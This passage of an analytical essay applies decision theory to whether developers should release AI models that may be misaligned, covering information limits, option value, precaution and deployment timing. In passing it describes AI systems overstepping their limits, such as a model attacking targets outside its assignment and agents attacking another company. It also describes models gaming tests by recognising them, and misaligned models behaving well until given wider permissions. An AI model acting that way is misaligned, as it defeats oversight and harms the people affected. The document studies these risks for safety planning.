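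Fudenberg and Liang show that information limits can improve the terms. For a group in which the treatment helps fewer than half, the best limit works in one direction only. The inputs may identify people whom the treatment is certain to help, but they must not single out anyone whose chance of success is below a chosen floor. A misaligned AI then cannot fill its quota with people who are certain to suffer harm. A higher floor also leaves the inputs able to identify fewer sure successes, so the best payoff falls. For a success rate p, the floor with the highest score is:

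floor = 1 − √((1 − p) ÷ 2η)

The designer uses no floor if this figure is negative, and ignores the AI if the figure reaches p. With p at 0.3 and η at 0.5, the floor is 1 − √0.7, or about 0.163. The inputs can identify up to 16.3% of the group as certain successes, leaving everyone else at the floor. The designer sets the treatment rate at the same 16.3%. An aligned AI then yields 0.163. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat people at the floor, who have a 16.3% chance of success, which yields 0.163 × (0.163 − 0.837), or about −0.110. The score is about 0.027, compared with 0 without the information limit.

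| η (weight on worst case) | α (weight on best case) | Floor on chance of success | Share treated | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | none | 30% | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.163 | −0.110 | 0.027 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 23.6% | 8.3% | 0.083 | −0.044 | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | AI ignored | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She now stops using the AI only when η reaches about 0.714. The optimism she needs to keep using it has fallen from α = 0.5 to about 0.286.

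When the treatment helps more than half of a group, the designer treats everyone by default and uses the AI to find people to leave out. The best limit on the AI's inputs is then reversed. The inputs may identify people the treatment is certain to harm, but not people it is certain to help, because a misaligned AI would deny those people treatment.

Information limits help less when a mistake does much more harm than a success does good. If the penalty for wrongly treating someone were 9 instead of 1, the same ratio as in full deployment, a designer with unrestricted inputs would need an α above 0.9 to use the AI on the 30% group. The best information limits would lower that threshold only to about 0.857.

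A floor is also hard to guarantee. To set one at 16.3%, the designer must know that no combination of inputs identifies people with a lower chance of success, even though she is assumed not to know how the inputs relate to success. Fudenberg and Liang assume that she can find or construct inputs with any limits she wants, and leave open how to derive realistic limits from real data. If a developer withholds information from a general-purpose model, the model may still infer it from other information.

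### Which groups to entrust first

With several groups, the designer also has to decide where to use the AI at all. Fudenberg and Liang's answer depends on how far each group's success rate is from 50%, the rate at which treating everyone and treating no one are equally good. If d is that distance, she should rely on the AI when η is below 1/(1 + 2d). Their example has three age groups:

| Age group | Success rate | Distance from 50% | Use the AI if η is below | Use the AI if α is above |
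|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44.4% | 5.6 points | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 0.556 | 0.444 |

A very cautious designer uses the AI only for the youngest group. As she gives the worst case less weight, she adds the middle group and then the oldest. All designers add the groups in this order and differ only in where they stop.

She has the most reason to delegate the most uncertain cases. Her own rule of treating everyone or no one does worst there, so an aligned AI has the most to add. She can also protect herself better against a misaligned AI in these cases, because the floor cannot be higher than the group's average. In the youngest group she can raise the floor almost to 44.4%, and then even a misaligned AI would treat people who have nearly an even chance of benefiting. In the oldest group the floor cannot exceed 10%, so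 a misaligned AI can always find people who are 90% likely to suffer harm.

A developer could use this order without knowing anything about its model, because the order depends only on how often an action succeeds in each group. The model would get the close calls first and the cases with an obvious answer last. But the order assumes that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm, the break-even success rate rises from 50% to 90%, and Fudenberg and Liang do not work out the best limits for groups between those rates. A developer with the stakes of the running example would probably have many tasks in that range.

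### When the odds of honesty are known

Fudenberg and Liang also describe a model by the economists Dworczak and Smolin, *Robust Trust* (2026), in which an informed AI gives advice. The AI is truthful with a known probability and otherwise misaligned, and the person it advises again maximises a weighted sum of the best and worst payoffs.

The 30% group shows how much a known probability would help. Suppose the AI knows exactly whom the treatment helps. With probability q it recommends treating those people, and otherwise it recommends treating everyone else. Following its advice yields 0.3q − 0.7(1 − q) = q − 0.7 on average, which is better than ignoring it if q is above 0.7. If the AI may choose only 30% of the group, q has to be above only 0.5. A designer who knows q needs no optimism weight in this simple case, but a developer doesn't know q.

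Tests might supply it if the AI could not recognise them. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen propose giving an AI a mixture of real tasks and tests without telling it which is which. As Fudenberg and Liang summarise the result, if the AI forgets earlier tasks and the tester can run enough tests, the tester does as well as possible. A misaligned AI either misbehaves and gets caught or behaves well to avoid detection. This result gives a developer another reason to make its tests realistic, but it offers little reassurance about a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning often includes remarks that it may be in a test.

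### A misaligned agent that knows more

People often delegate to agents who do not fully share their aims. An investor may use an adviser whose fees she dislikes, because the adviser knows more than she does. In Herrmann and colleagues' model of this trade-off, the person who delegates (the principal) considers an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the range of problems and options open to it.

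Their theorem sets a very high standard for delegating every decision. Whenever the principal would think one act better than another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must think so too. If there is even one exception, it is possible to construct a decision that she should have kept for herself.

Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less agreement. Suppose a principal who gives rain a probability of 0.5 must accept or refuse a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent has evidence that settles whether it will rain, but responds far too timidly, giving rain a probability of 0.6 when it is certain and 0.4 when it is impossible. If she had the same evidence, she would disagree with many of the agent's choices, such as refusing to pay 0.9 for a bet that is sure to pay 1. She should still let it decide, because it never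 does worse than she would on her own and sometimes does better.

Another example shows how misalignment can cancel an advantage in knowledge. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before choosing. If he wanted what she wants, delegating to him would give her about 2.33. But half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, his choices give her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict but report a much wider gap, partly because their total leaves out two cases in which Bob chooses well.)

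Greater reach, meaning access to more options, can reverse this. In a third example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. Both choose sensibly, and the average payoff is about 0.67 for her boxes and 1.90 for his. Bob could keep up to about 1.23 per box and Alice would still gain by delegating. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because the extra options may include harmful ones.

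This approach requires the principal to have credences about the agent's beliefs and aims. A developer that applied it to the running example would be maximising expected utility, as before. The model is more useful for comparing systems. For a narrow task, a developer might do better with the less aligned of two systems if that system is much more accurate and its reach is small. Herrmann and colleagues recommend making such calculations in advance for one-off and high-impact decisions, since people can learn by trial and error only when mistakes do little harm.

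### Could a more capable AI settle the question?

Some developers hope to hand the alignment problem to AI systems. Dominitz and Manski give a reason for caution, although they study prediction from incomplete data and do not model a release decision. They regard missing data as a test case for claims about superintelligence because collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The same is true of situations that a developer's tests leave out.

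Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence in decision making is largely the ability to draw up a realistic list of possible states of the world. They use the term "incredible certitude" for listing too few states, as a developer does when it plans a release as though the system could only be aligned. Someone who lists too many states ignores credible information.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will outperform people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. This forecast could be wrong, but their point about data does not depend on it, because even a much more capable analyst would have only the same uninformative test results. A more capable system could still help by proposing a different kind of measurement, such as a new way to inspect a model's internal states, and they agree that new kinds of data can close such gaps. Their argument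 is therefore a stronger objection to asking an AI system to interpret old tests than to asking it to design new ones.

### Dividing computing power

Developers also have to decide how many resources to put into making models safer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that divides its computing power between capabilities research (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). Within 18 months, the company's models progress from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

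In the model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger from then on, so the same knowledge does more good if it comes early.

A regulator allows customers to lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them. The customers' share of computing power can therefore fall from 45% to about 35.2% (0.885² × 45%), which raises the share for safety research to 14.8%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and then tapers off, with the same loss to customers, the probability falls to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, this early emphasis on safety research lowers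 it to about 14%.

Taking computing power from capability research would give safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it would also delay better models. In Gan's baseline, the company should also slow capability research if customers could use less than 63.5% of its computing power once that research is finished. The choice also depends on how much computing power research already uses, because taking one percentage point from a larger programme delays it less. If research uses more than about 64%, capability research is the better source however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing expenses went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that computing power for extra safety research should come from slowing capability work, though the 73% also includes free users and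 the company's internal use.

Gan uses minimax regret for a regulator who must commit to fixed shares without knowing how safety research works. The paper lists 13 possibilities, which differ, for instance, in how productive the research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. Regret is the probability of catastrophe minus the probability that a regulator who knew the truth could have achieved with fixed shares. In the ten possibilities where safety work does not also advance capabilities, the shares this rule selects have a regret of at most 0.15 percentage points. In the other three, regret reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the computing power freed when research finishes. Finding out whether safety work advances capabilities would remove that regret, but finding out whether the work is productive would not reduce it.

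A choice can have a small regret and still carry an enormous risk. If danger continues after the 18 months, the same shares leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, and the regret is small only because the other permitted choices are almost as bad. Stopping is not permitted because Gan requires every plan to reach the final level of capability within 12 months of the original date. A developer that defends a plan with this method shows only that the plan compares well with the listed alternatives, which could all be unacceptable.

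### What the models assume about the AI and its mistakes

The models leave out different parts of the developer's problem:

| Model | Probabilities | Conduct of the AI | Permanence of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Liang | Known success rates, no probability of alignment | Helps or harms as much as its limits allow | One choice, with a bounded loss for each person |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Credences about the agent's beliefs, values and reach | Pursues its own aims | One choice, with learning by repetition as an extension |
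| Gan | Assumed level of danger, no probabilities for how safety research works | Makes no choices | Loss of control is permanent |

Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI does all the harm it can but always keeps to its quota. A real model might break out of its restrictions, as Astra did when it attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. Suppose the restrictions in the running example fail 10% of the time when the model is misaligned, and that a failure loses the full 900. The expected payoff of restricted deployment under misalignment then falls from −40 to −126, and restricted deployment beats holding back only if the credence in alignment is above about 0.68, rather than 0.4.

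These models also leave out an AI that behaves well now to earn more freedom later. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer chooses only once, so a misaligned AI gains nothing by waiting. They suggest studying a version in which the designer watches the outcomes and learns whether the AI is aligned, at the risk of early harm. A misaligned AI willing to wait could defeat that plan by treating the right patients until the designer raised its quota.

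The medical setting also spreads the risk over many people, each of whom can lose at most 1. Releasing a model can be a single decision with one very large possible loss, in which case a good average over many cases is no reassurance. Gan includes a permanent catastrophe but takes its probability as given, so a developer with uninformative tests would have to find that probability elsewhere.

None of the models derives the optimism weight. Fudenberg and Liang work out the best limits for every η and leave the choice of η to the designer's preferences. Their results can still narrow a dispute about it. For the 30% group, one person with an α of 0.4 and another with 0.7 should both use the AI. The first would let it treat 8.3% of the group and set a floor of 23.6% on the chance of success, while the second would let it treat 30% and set no floor.

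## What changes when the stakes are high and the choice cannot be undone?

A company may earn back a billion dollars, while the extinction of a beetle species is permanent even if the loss is not very large. A misaligned AI system might do damage that is both enormous and irreversible, so arguments for caution often treat size and irreversibility as one consideration, but they affect a decision differently. The larger the possible loss, the more confident a developer must be before fully deploying a model. Irreversibility gives the developer a reason to wait, but only if it can learn something by waiting.

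### How the size of the loss changes the decision

In the running example, a developer that fully deploys a misaligned model loses 900. Let the loss be L instead. Compared with restricted deployment, full deployment then brings an extra 40 if the model is aligned (100 instead of 60) and costs an extra L − 40 if it is misaligned. Under Hurwicz's criterion, full deployment scores higher when 40α is greater than (L − 40)(1 − α), which means:

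α > 1 − 40/L

The threshold is about 0.956 at L = 900, as before, and 0.9996 at L = 90,000. A developer that maximises expected utility needs a credence in alignment just as high.

A threshold of 0.9996 corresponds to odds of about 2,250 to 1, and one of 0.956 to odds of 21.5 to 1. A developer that starts at even odds and collects independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, passes the lower threshold after three results and the higher one after only eight. But if there is a 1% chance that a misaligned model would recognise every test of this kind and pass them all, no number of passes can raise the odds above 100 to 1. A developer facing the larger loss could then not reach the higher threshold with these tests.

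High stakes do not always demand more confidence, because the possible gain may grow along with the loss. If full deployment of an aligned model gains G, the threshold becomes (L − 40)/(G + L − 100):

| Gain if aligned (G) | Loss if misaligned (L) | Optimism weight or credence needed for full deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.956 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 0.9996 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.90 |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 0.50 |

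The loss is the same in the last three rows, but the threshold falls from near certainty to one half because it depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain. Someone who says that a risk of extinction calls for near certainty is assuming that no possible gain could be large enough to lower the threshold.

A huge possible gain supports full deployment only if the cautious alternative cannot achieve it. Suppose full deployment of an aligned model would gain 90,000 and restricted deployment would gain 80,000. Full deployment then adds only 10,000, and the threshold returns to about 0.90. A developer that cites cures for diseases as a reason for wide release should therefore explain why a restricted release to medical researchers would not produce them.

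### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) showed how irreversibility affects a decision. The standard example is a piece of wild land that its owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the land will be in its natural state.

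Suppose that building on the wild land earns 2 this year. From next year on, the buildings will be worth 8 if the land is ordinary and −6 if it is precious. The two are equally likely, so the average is 1, and building now is worth 2 + 1 = 3 on average. An owner who uses only averages will value waiting at 1, the average value of building next year, and will build now. But if she will know next year whether the land is precious, she can wait and build only if it is ordinary. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so she should wait.

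Her mistake was to leave out what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, which in words is:

option value = average payoff when choosing after learning − best average payoff when choosing before learning

Here it is 4 − 1 = 3. It can never be negative, because a person who learns more can always ignore the new information and act as she would have without it. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the owner in the example cares only about averages and still does better by waiting.

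Building now can be the better choice even when the option value is positive. If building earned 5 this year instead of 2, building now would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth 4. The option value would still be 3, but the owner should build. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct an economist who had confused option value with the net gain from waiting. They quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, since irreversibility only reduces its benefits.

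According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, finds an implicit understanding of option value in American environmental statutes. He also describes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which a society gives something up to preserve the status quo while it gathers information. This sacrifice is worthwhile only if the information might arrive.

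### Waiting for a test

Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.5 that its model is aligned. It can restrict deployment now, which has an expected utility of 10 but cannot be undone, so a test invented later would be of no use. Or it can hold the model back for one period, which lowers its utility by c. During that period, with probability q, someone invents a test that shows whether the model is aligned.

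If the test arrives, the developer deploys fully if the model is aligned and holds back if it is misaligned, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on average. If no test arrives, the developer restricts deployment as it would have done at first, for 10. The expected utility of waiting is therefore:

50q + 10(1 − q) − c = 10 + 40q − c

Waiting is better than acting now if the loss from waiting is less than 40q, where q is the chance of a test. If that chance is one in four, for example, the developer should wait when the loss is below 10.

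The figure of 40 does not depend on the credence of 0.5, because knowing the truth improves on restricted deployment by 40 whether the model is aligned (100 instead of 60) or misaligned (0 instead of −40). The same rule therefore works for any developer that would otherwise restrict deployment, meaning one with a credence between 0.4 and about 0.956. Two such developers can disagree about whether a model is aligned and still agree about whether to wait, provided they agree about q and c. This is useful because people can debate the prospects of a research programme even when they have no evidence about the model itself.

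An imperfect test is worth less. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. At a credence of 0.5, the developer would choose restricted deployment after a pass and hold back after a failure. This policy has an expected value of 0.475 × 60 − 0.05 × 40 = 26.5, which is 16.5 more than acting now, so the developer should accept a loss of at most 16.5q to wait for the test. It should accept no loss to wait for a test that a misaligned model would pass as often as an aligned one.

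If no test will ever separate the hypotheses, q is 0 and the argument for waiting no longer applies. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker will not learn from the delay. The developer still has good reason to avoid full deployment because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, but that reason will be just as strong next year. The developer should restrict deployment or refuse to release the model, and should not describe a permanent refusal as a pause.

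Research can raise q, the chance of a test. Suppose waiting lowers the payoff by 5 and q is 0.1. The developer should act now, because the expected gain from a test is only 40 × 0.1 = 4. If a research programme raised q to 0.3, waiting would be worth 10 + 12 − 5 = 17, compared with 10 for acting now, so the programme would be worth up to 7 to the developer. Interpretability research, for instance, is valuable in this way even before it finds anything, and it is more valuable to a developer that is prepared to wait for the results.

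A developer seldom knows whether a suitable test exists to be found. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.5 that one does, and that if so, researchers have an even chance of finding it in each period. Each failure should make the developer more doubtful:

| Periods without a test | Credence that a test exists | Chance of finding one next period (q) | Most that another period of waiting is worth (40q) |
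|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 2.2 |

If each period of waiting lowers the payoff by 5, the developer should wait for up to two periods and then restrict deployment. Option value is therefore a stronger reason for a delay with a review date than for an open-ended one. New results could lengthen the delay if they suggested that a test was close.

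### Evidence that comes only from building or using the system

The argument so far assumes that information arrives while the developer does nothing with the model. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. For example, people can study whether the plants in a forest have medicinal uses without cutting down the forest. In dependent learning, only development itself produces the information. An oil company probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea off California. The case for some development is stronger when learning depends on it.

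Fisher and Hanemann think that independent learning is more common in environmental disputes, because the uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy. The balance is probably different in AI, because the hypotheses about a model differ on how it would behave in real use, and real use may be the only setting the model cannot mistake for a test. Hubinger's worry about training on long real-world tasks is also hard to study without training some model that way.

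The decision depends largely on how much a developer can learn from a given amount of development. If a small amount reveals nearly everything, a developer should do that much and stop. A developer can train a model without releasing it, just as an oil company can drill one well without building an oil field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that safety research should speed up sharply once a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then probe the real system in confined conditions and use its abilities in their work. He expects the fastest progress to last for weeks or months, with slower but still good progress for about a year. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is to reach high capability quickly and then pause before deployment.

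Bostrom's plan assumes that developers can safely learn about a system between building it and deploying it. That assumption needs support, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company before anyone had released them. A developer that builds a system to study it should count the chance of an escape among the risks of the study.

### Precaution when probabilities are missing

A developer that expects no useful test may still want a principled reason to be cautious. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered one in 2006, in a defence of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious dangers without waiting for proof. He imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities would be foolhardy to risk the bullet for an extra $50. Maximin gives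 the right answer here, and Gardiner took from John Rawls three conditions under which it is reasonable to follow that rule:

- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- she cares little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options she rejects have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster cannot dictate the choice.

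A developer whose test results fit both hypotheses nearly meets the first condition, though less so if it can defend a range of credences. Whether it meets the other two depends on which options it compares. If it chooses restricted over full deployment, it gives up a possible extra gain of 40 to avoid a possible extra loss of 860. It then meets both conditions if the 900 loss from full deployment stands for a catastrophe. If it holds the model back instead of restricting deployment, it gives up a possible gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 40. Neither condition holds in this comparison, because the gain is worth having and the loss is bearable. Gardiner's argument therefore supports ruling out full deployment, but it does not support holding the model back, which is the option maximin finally selects.

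Deciding whether a threat is realistic also requires a rough judgement of its probability, which the argument was designed to avoid. Misalignment meets the requirement fairly easily, since even optimists such as Leike take it seriously. Other threats are harder to classify, and what seems realistic can change. Gardiner applied his conditions to climate change and genetically modified crops, but Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a badly dated example.

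Economists often object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that this example relies on probabilities the chooser is assumed not to have. An observer might still infer probabilities from her choices, but Sunstein points out that an observer could do the same for his two dogs, so the inference doesn't show that she knows the probabilities.

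Sunstein also objects that the argument risks being trivial when avoiding a catastrophe costs nothing, because everyone already agrees that people should avoid it. When avoiding it is expensive, a society that followed maximin could spend everything on the first of ten uncertain catastrophes and have nothing left for serious harms that were 90% likely. He also thinks that complete ignorance is rare, because regulators can usually at least place a probability within some range.

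Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin would require banning it, but a country that can easily bear a $10 million loss should probably allow it. This rough comparison doesn't need probabilities, but it does need a common scale for good and bad outcomes. When the worst case is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

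The maximin choice also depends on the harm that caution could cause. Suppose that holding back a model left people exposed to another danger, valued at −50, that either kind of release would remove. Restricted deployment would then be the maximin choice, because its worst outcome, −40, would be the least bad. A precautionary argument can therefore support either releasing the model or holding it back until someone works out how much harm delay would do.

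### What delay costs

Worley assumes the loss from developing safe AI later than possible is small compared with the loss from developing unsafe AI. Bostrom disputes this from the standpoint of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have an operation that could kill her. She will certainly die without it, and if she dies while waiting for a better surgeon, that loss is also irreversible.

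His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 years if it succeeds and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but it depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. Bostrom also considers discounting future years by 3% a year. With his constant death rates, life without superintelligence is then worth about 18 present years and life with it about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. The highest acceptable risk would rise again if we assumed that the later years would be much better than present ones.

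A choice between now and never leaves out the option of making the system safer first. Bostrom includes this option in his later models, where each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe but more people die of other causes. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the system safe, while with slow progress waiting does little to reduce the risk, as with a small q in the waiting example. If the initial risk is extreme and safety hardly improves, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

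The economist Charles Jones asked how great a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth, and found that the acceptable risk could be large if AI also lowered death rates. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to allow for a pause to work on safety and for growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

Bostrom also considers a developer that bases its launch date on tests. He assumes the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and that a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. Leaving aside any improvement in the system, one pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%. The developer can therefore launch early after several passes and delay after failures. But Bostrom assumes the tests are informative, which they would not be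 if dangerous systems recognised and passed them.

Bostrom's calculations count only the interests of people who already exist. He acknowledges that even very long delays could be best from a viewpoint that includes all future generations, if the delays make extinction less likely. He also says that his models do not by themselves recommend a policy. A badly designed pause might drive research into secret military programmes, or come so early that people refuse to support a later one that would do more good.

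Bostrom asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, which is a much larger question than whether one company should release one model. If other companies offer similar models, one company's delay of a few months may do patients very little harm. The delay does more harm if a less careful competitor takes the company's place. In the waiting example, c should include only the losses that the developer's own delay would cause. It should include the deaths Bostrom counts only if the developer's model would have prevented them.

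Developers and governments can also spend money to reduce the risk without delaying anything. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use to set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average annual output per person, which is about $85,000. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

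In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and measures that lower a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%.

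The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, just as delay isn't worthwhile if it yields no information. With the baseline risk of 1%, for example, the best amount falls to zero if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Jones has no measurement of how well spending works, so his exact percentages deserve little confidence. But his argument shows that, even with no weight given to future generations, large sums can be justified at risks far below those that most AI researchers report in surveys. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

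Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions are more compatible than their tones suggest. If spending speeds up safety research, a given reduction in risk requires a shorter delay, and fewer people die because of the delay.

### Trial and error when the first mistake is final

People usually defend a working belief by saying experience will correct it. A software company, for example, assumes a new feature works, releases it, and fixes whatever breaks. The assumption may be poorly supported, but it does little harm because the company survives its mistakes and learns from them.

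This defence fails if the first serious mistake is final. Suppose that each release carries a 2% chance of a disaster. If disasters are recoverable, a developer can expect about one in 50 releases and can use it to make later models safer. If they are final, the chance of getting through all 50 releases is about 36%, and nobody can learn from a failure. Until a disaster happens, the developer has a perfect record, which it may take as evidence that its working belief is true.

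A record with no disasters is weak evidence when the possible loss, L, is very large. In the running example, full deployment is the best choice only if the probability of misalignment is below 40/L. To show with 95% confidence that misaligned models are rarer than this, a developer would need 66 comparable releases without a disaster if L is 900, and about 6,700 if L is 90,000. These figures hold only if every misaligned model would have caused a disaster by now and future models will resemble past ones.

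In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They argue that it is especially serious for advanced AI, because some possible disasters have never happened and nobody has thought of others. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate how likely and costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

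This method lets people find some mistakes without making them. But the estimates are still judgements that no one can check against a record of similar events. They may be most useful for finding precautions that work in many scenarios, such as a reliable way to shut a model down.

Trial and error becomes reasonable again if a developer can make its trials small and reversible. Suppose that the developer with a credence of 0.5 treats the first tenth of a restricted deployment as a pilot, which yields 6 if the model is aligned and −4 if it is misaligned. The remainder would yield 54 or −36. If a misaligned model has a 90% chance of revealing itself during the pilot, and the developer then stops, the expected utility is:

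0.5 × (6 + 54) + 0.5 × (−4 − 0.1 × 36) = 26.2

Without the possibility of stopping, it is only 10. The developer gains 16.2 because it can act on what the pilot reveals.

Small trials don't help if a misaligned model behaves well until it has wider permissions, so they mainly correct errors that appear when little is at stake, such as poor judgement. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping each stage similar to the last, so that no single step gives such a model much to gain by changing its behaviour.

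The pilot must also be as reversible as it seems. If a misaligned model had a 6% chance of escaping its restrictions during the pilot and causing the full loss of 900, the expected utility would fall by 0.5 × 0.06 × 900 = 27, and the developer would do better never to release the model. A developer can fairly easily withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers. It cannot undo publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because it cannot recall copies that other people have made. Giving a model control of a power grid may be reversible in principle but not in practice if the operators dismiss the staff who used to run the grid.

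A developer can keep such steps reversible by retaining the old system and the people who know how to use it, by limiting the model's access to money and other computers, and by deciding in advance which results will require stopping. These measures involve some loss even when the model is aligned. In the pilot example, a developer should accept a loss of up to 16.2 for them if it could not stop in time without them, and no loss if it would continue regardless of the pilot's results.

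## How do AI developers decide, and whose optimism counts?

### Anthropic's three scenarios

AI companies have to make these decisions in practice, and some have published their reasoning. An early example is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it divided the possibilities into three scenarios:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
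- In intermediate scenarios, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore resolved to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This puts the burden of proof on the optimistic hypothesis. When tests cannot tell two hypotheses apart, developers reject the one with the burden of proof by default, so where they place the burden can determine their decision.

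Anthropic does not seem to follow maximin, although its resolution could be read that way. A developer that followed maximin in the running example would release nothing, and Anthropic has released many models. The resolution is more cautious if it requires more evidence, but Anthropic did not specify how much is sufficient.

An Anthropic researcher said at the time that the company had no official probability for each scenario, but that views inside it averaged out to roughly equal odds across the range, with little evidence so far to shift them. The researcher added that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence that it won't cause a catastrophe.

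The running example supports this. Suppose a developer gives the pessimistic scenario a probability of one third and expects its model to be aligned in the other two scenarios. Its credence in alignment is then about 0.67, so restricted deployment has an expected utility of about 27 and full deployment about −233. To justify full deployment, the developer would need evidence about 11 times as likely under alignment as under misalignment. Ordinary test results cannot provide that evidence if the pessimistic scenario looks like the optimistic one.

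### A portfolio for research and a single choice about scaling

Anthropic responded to its uncertainty with a range of research projects. Some develop techniques for making AI systems safer, and others develop ways to measure how safe a system is. The safety techniques could prevent a catastrophe in an intermediate scenario. In a pessimistic scenario, the failure of those techniques would be a warning, and better measurements could help persuade the rest of the world to stop.

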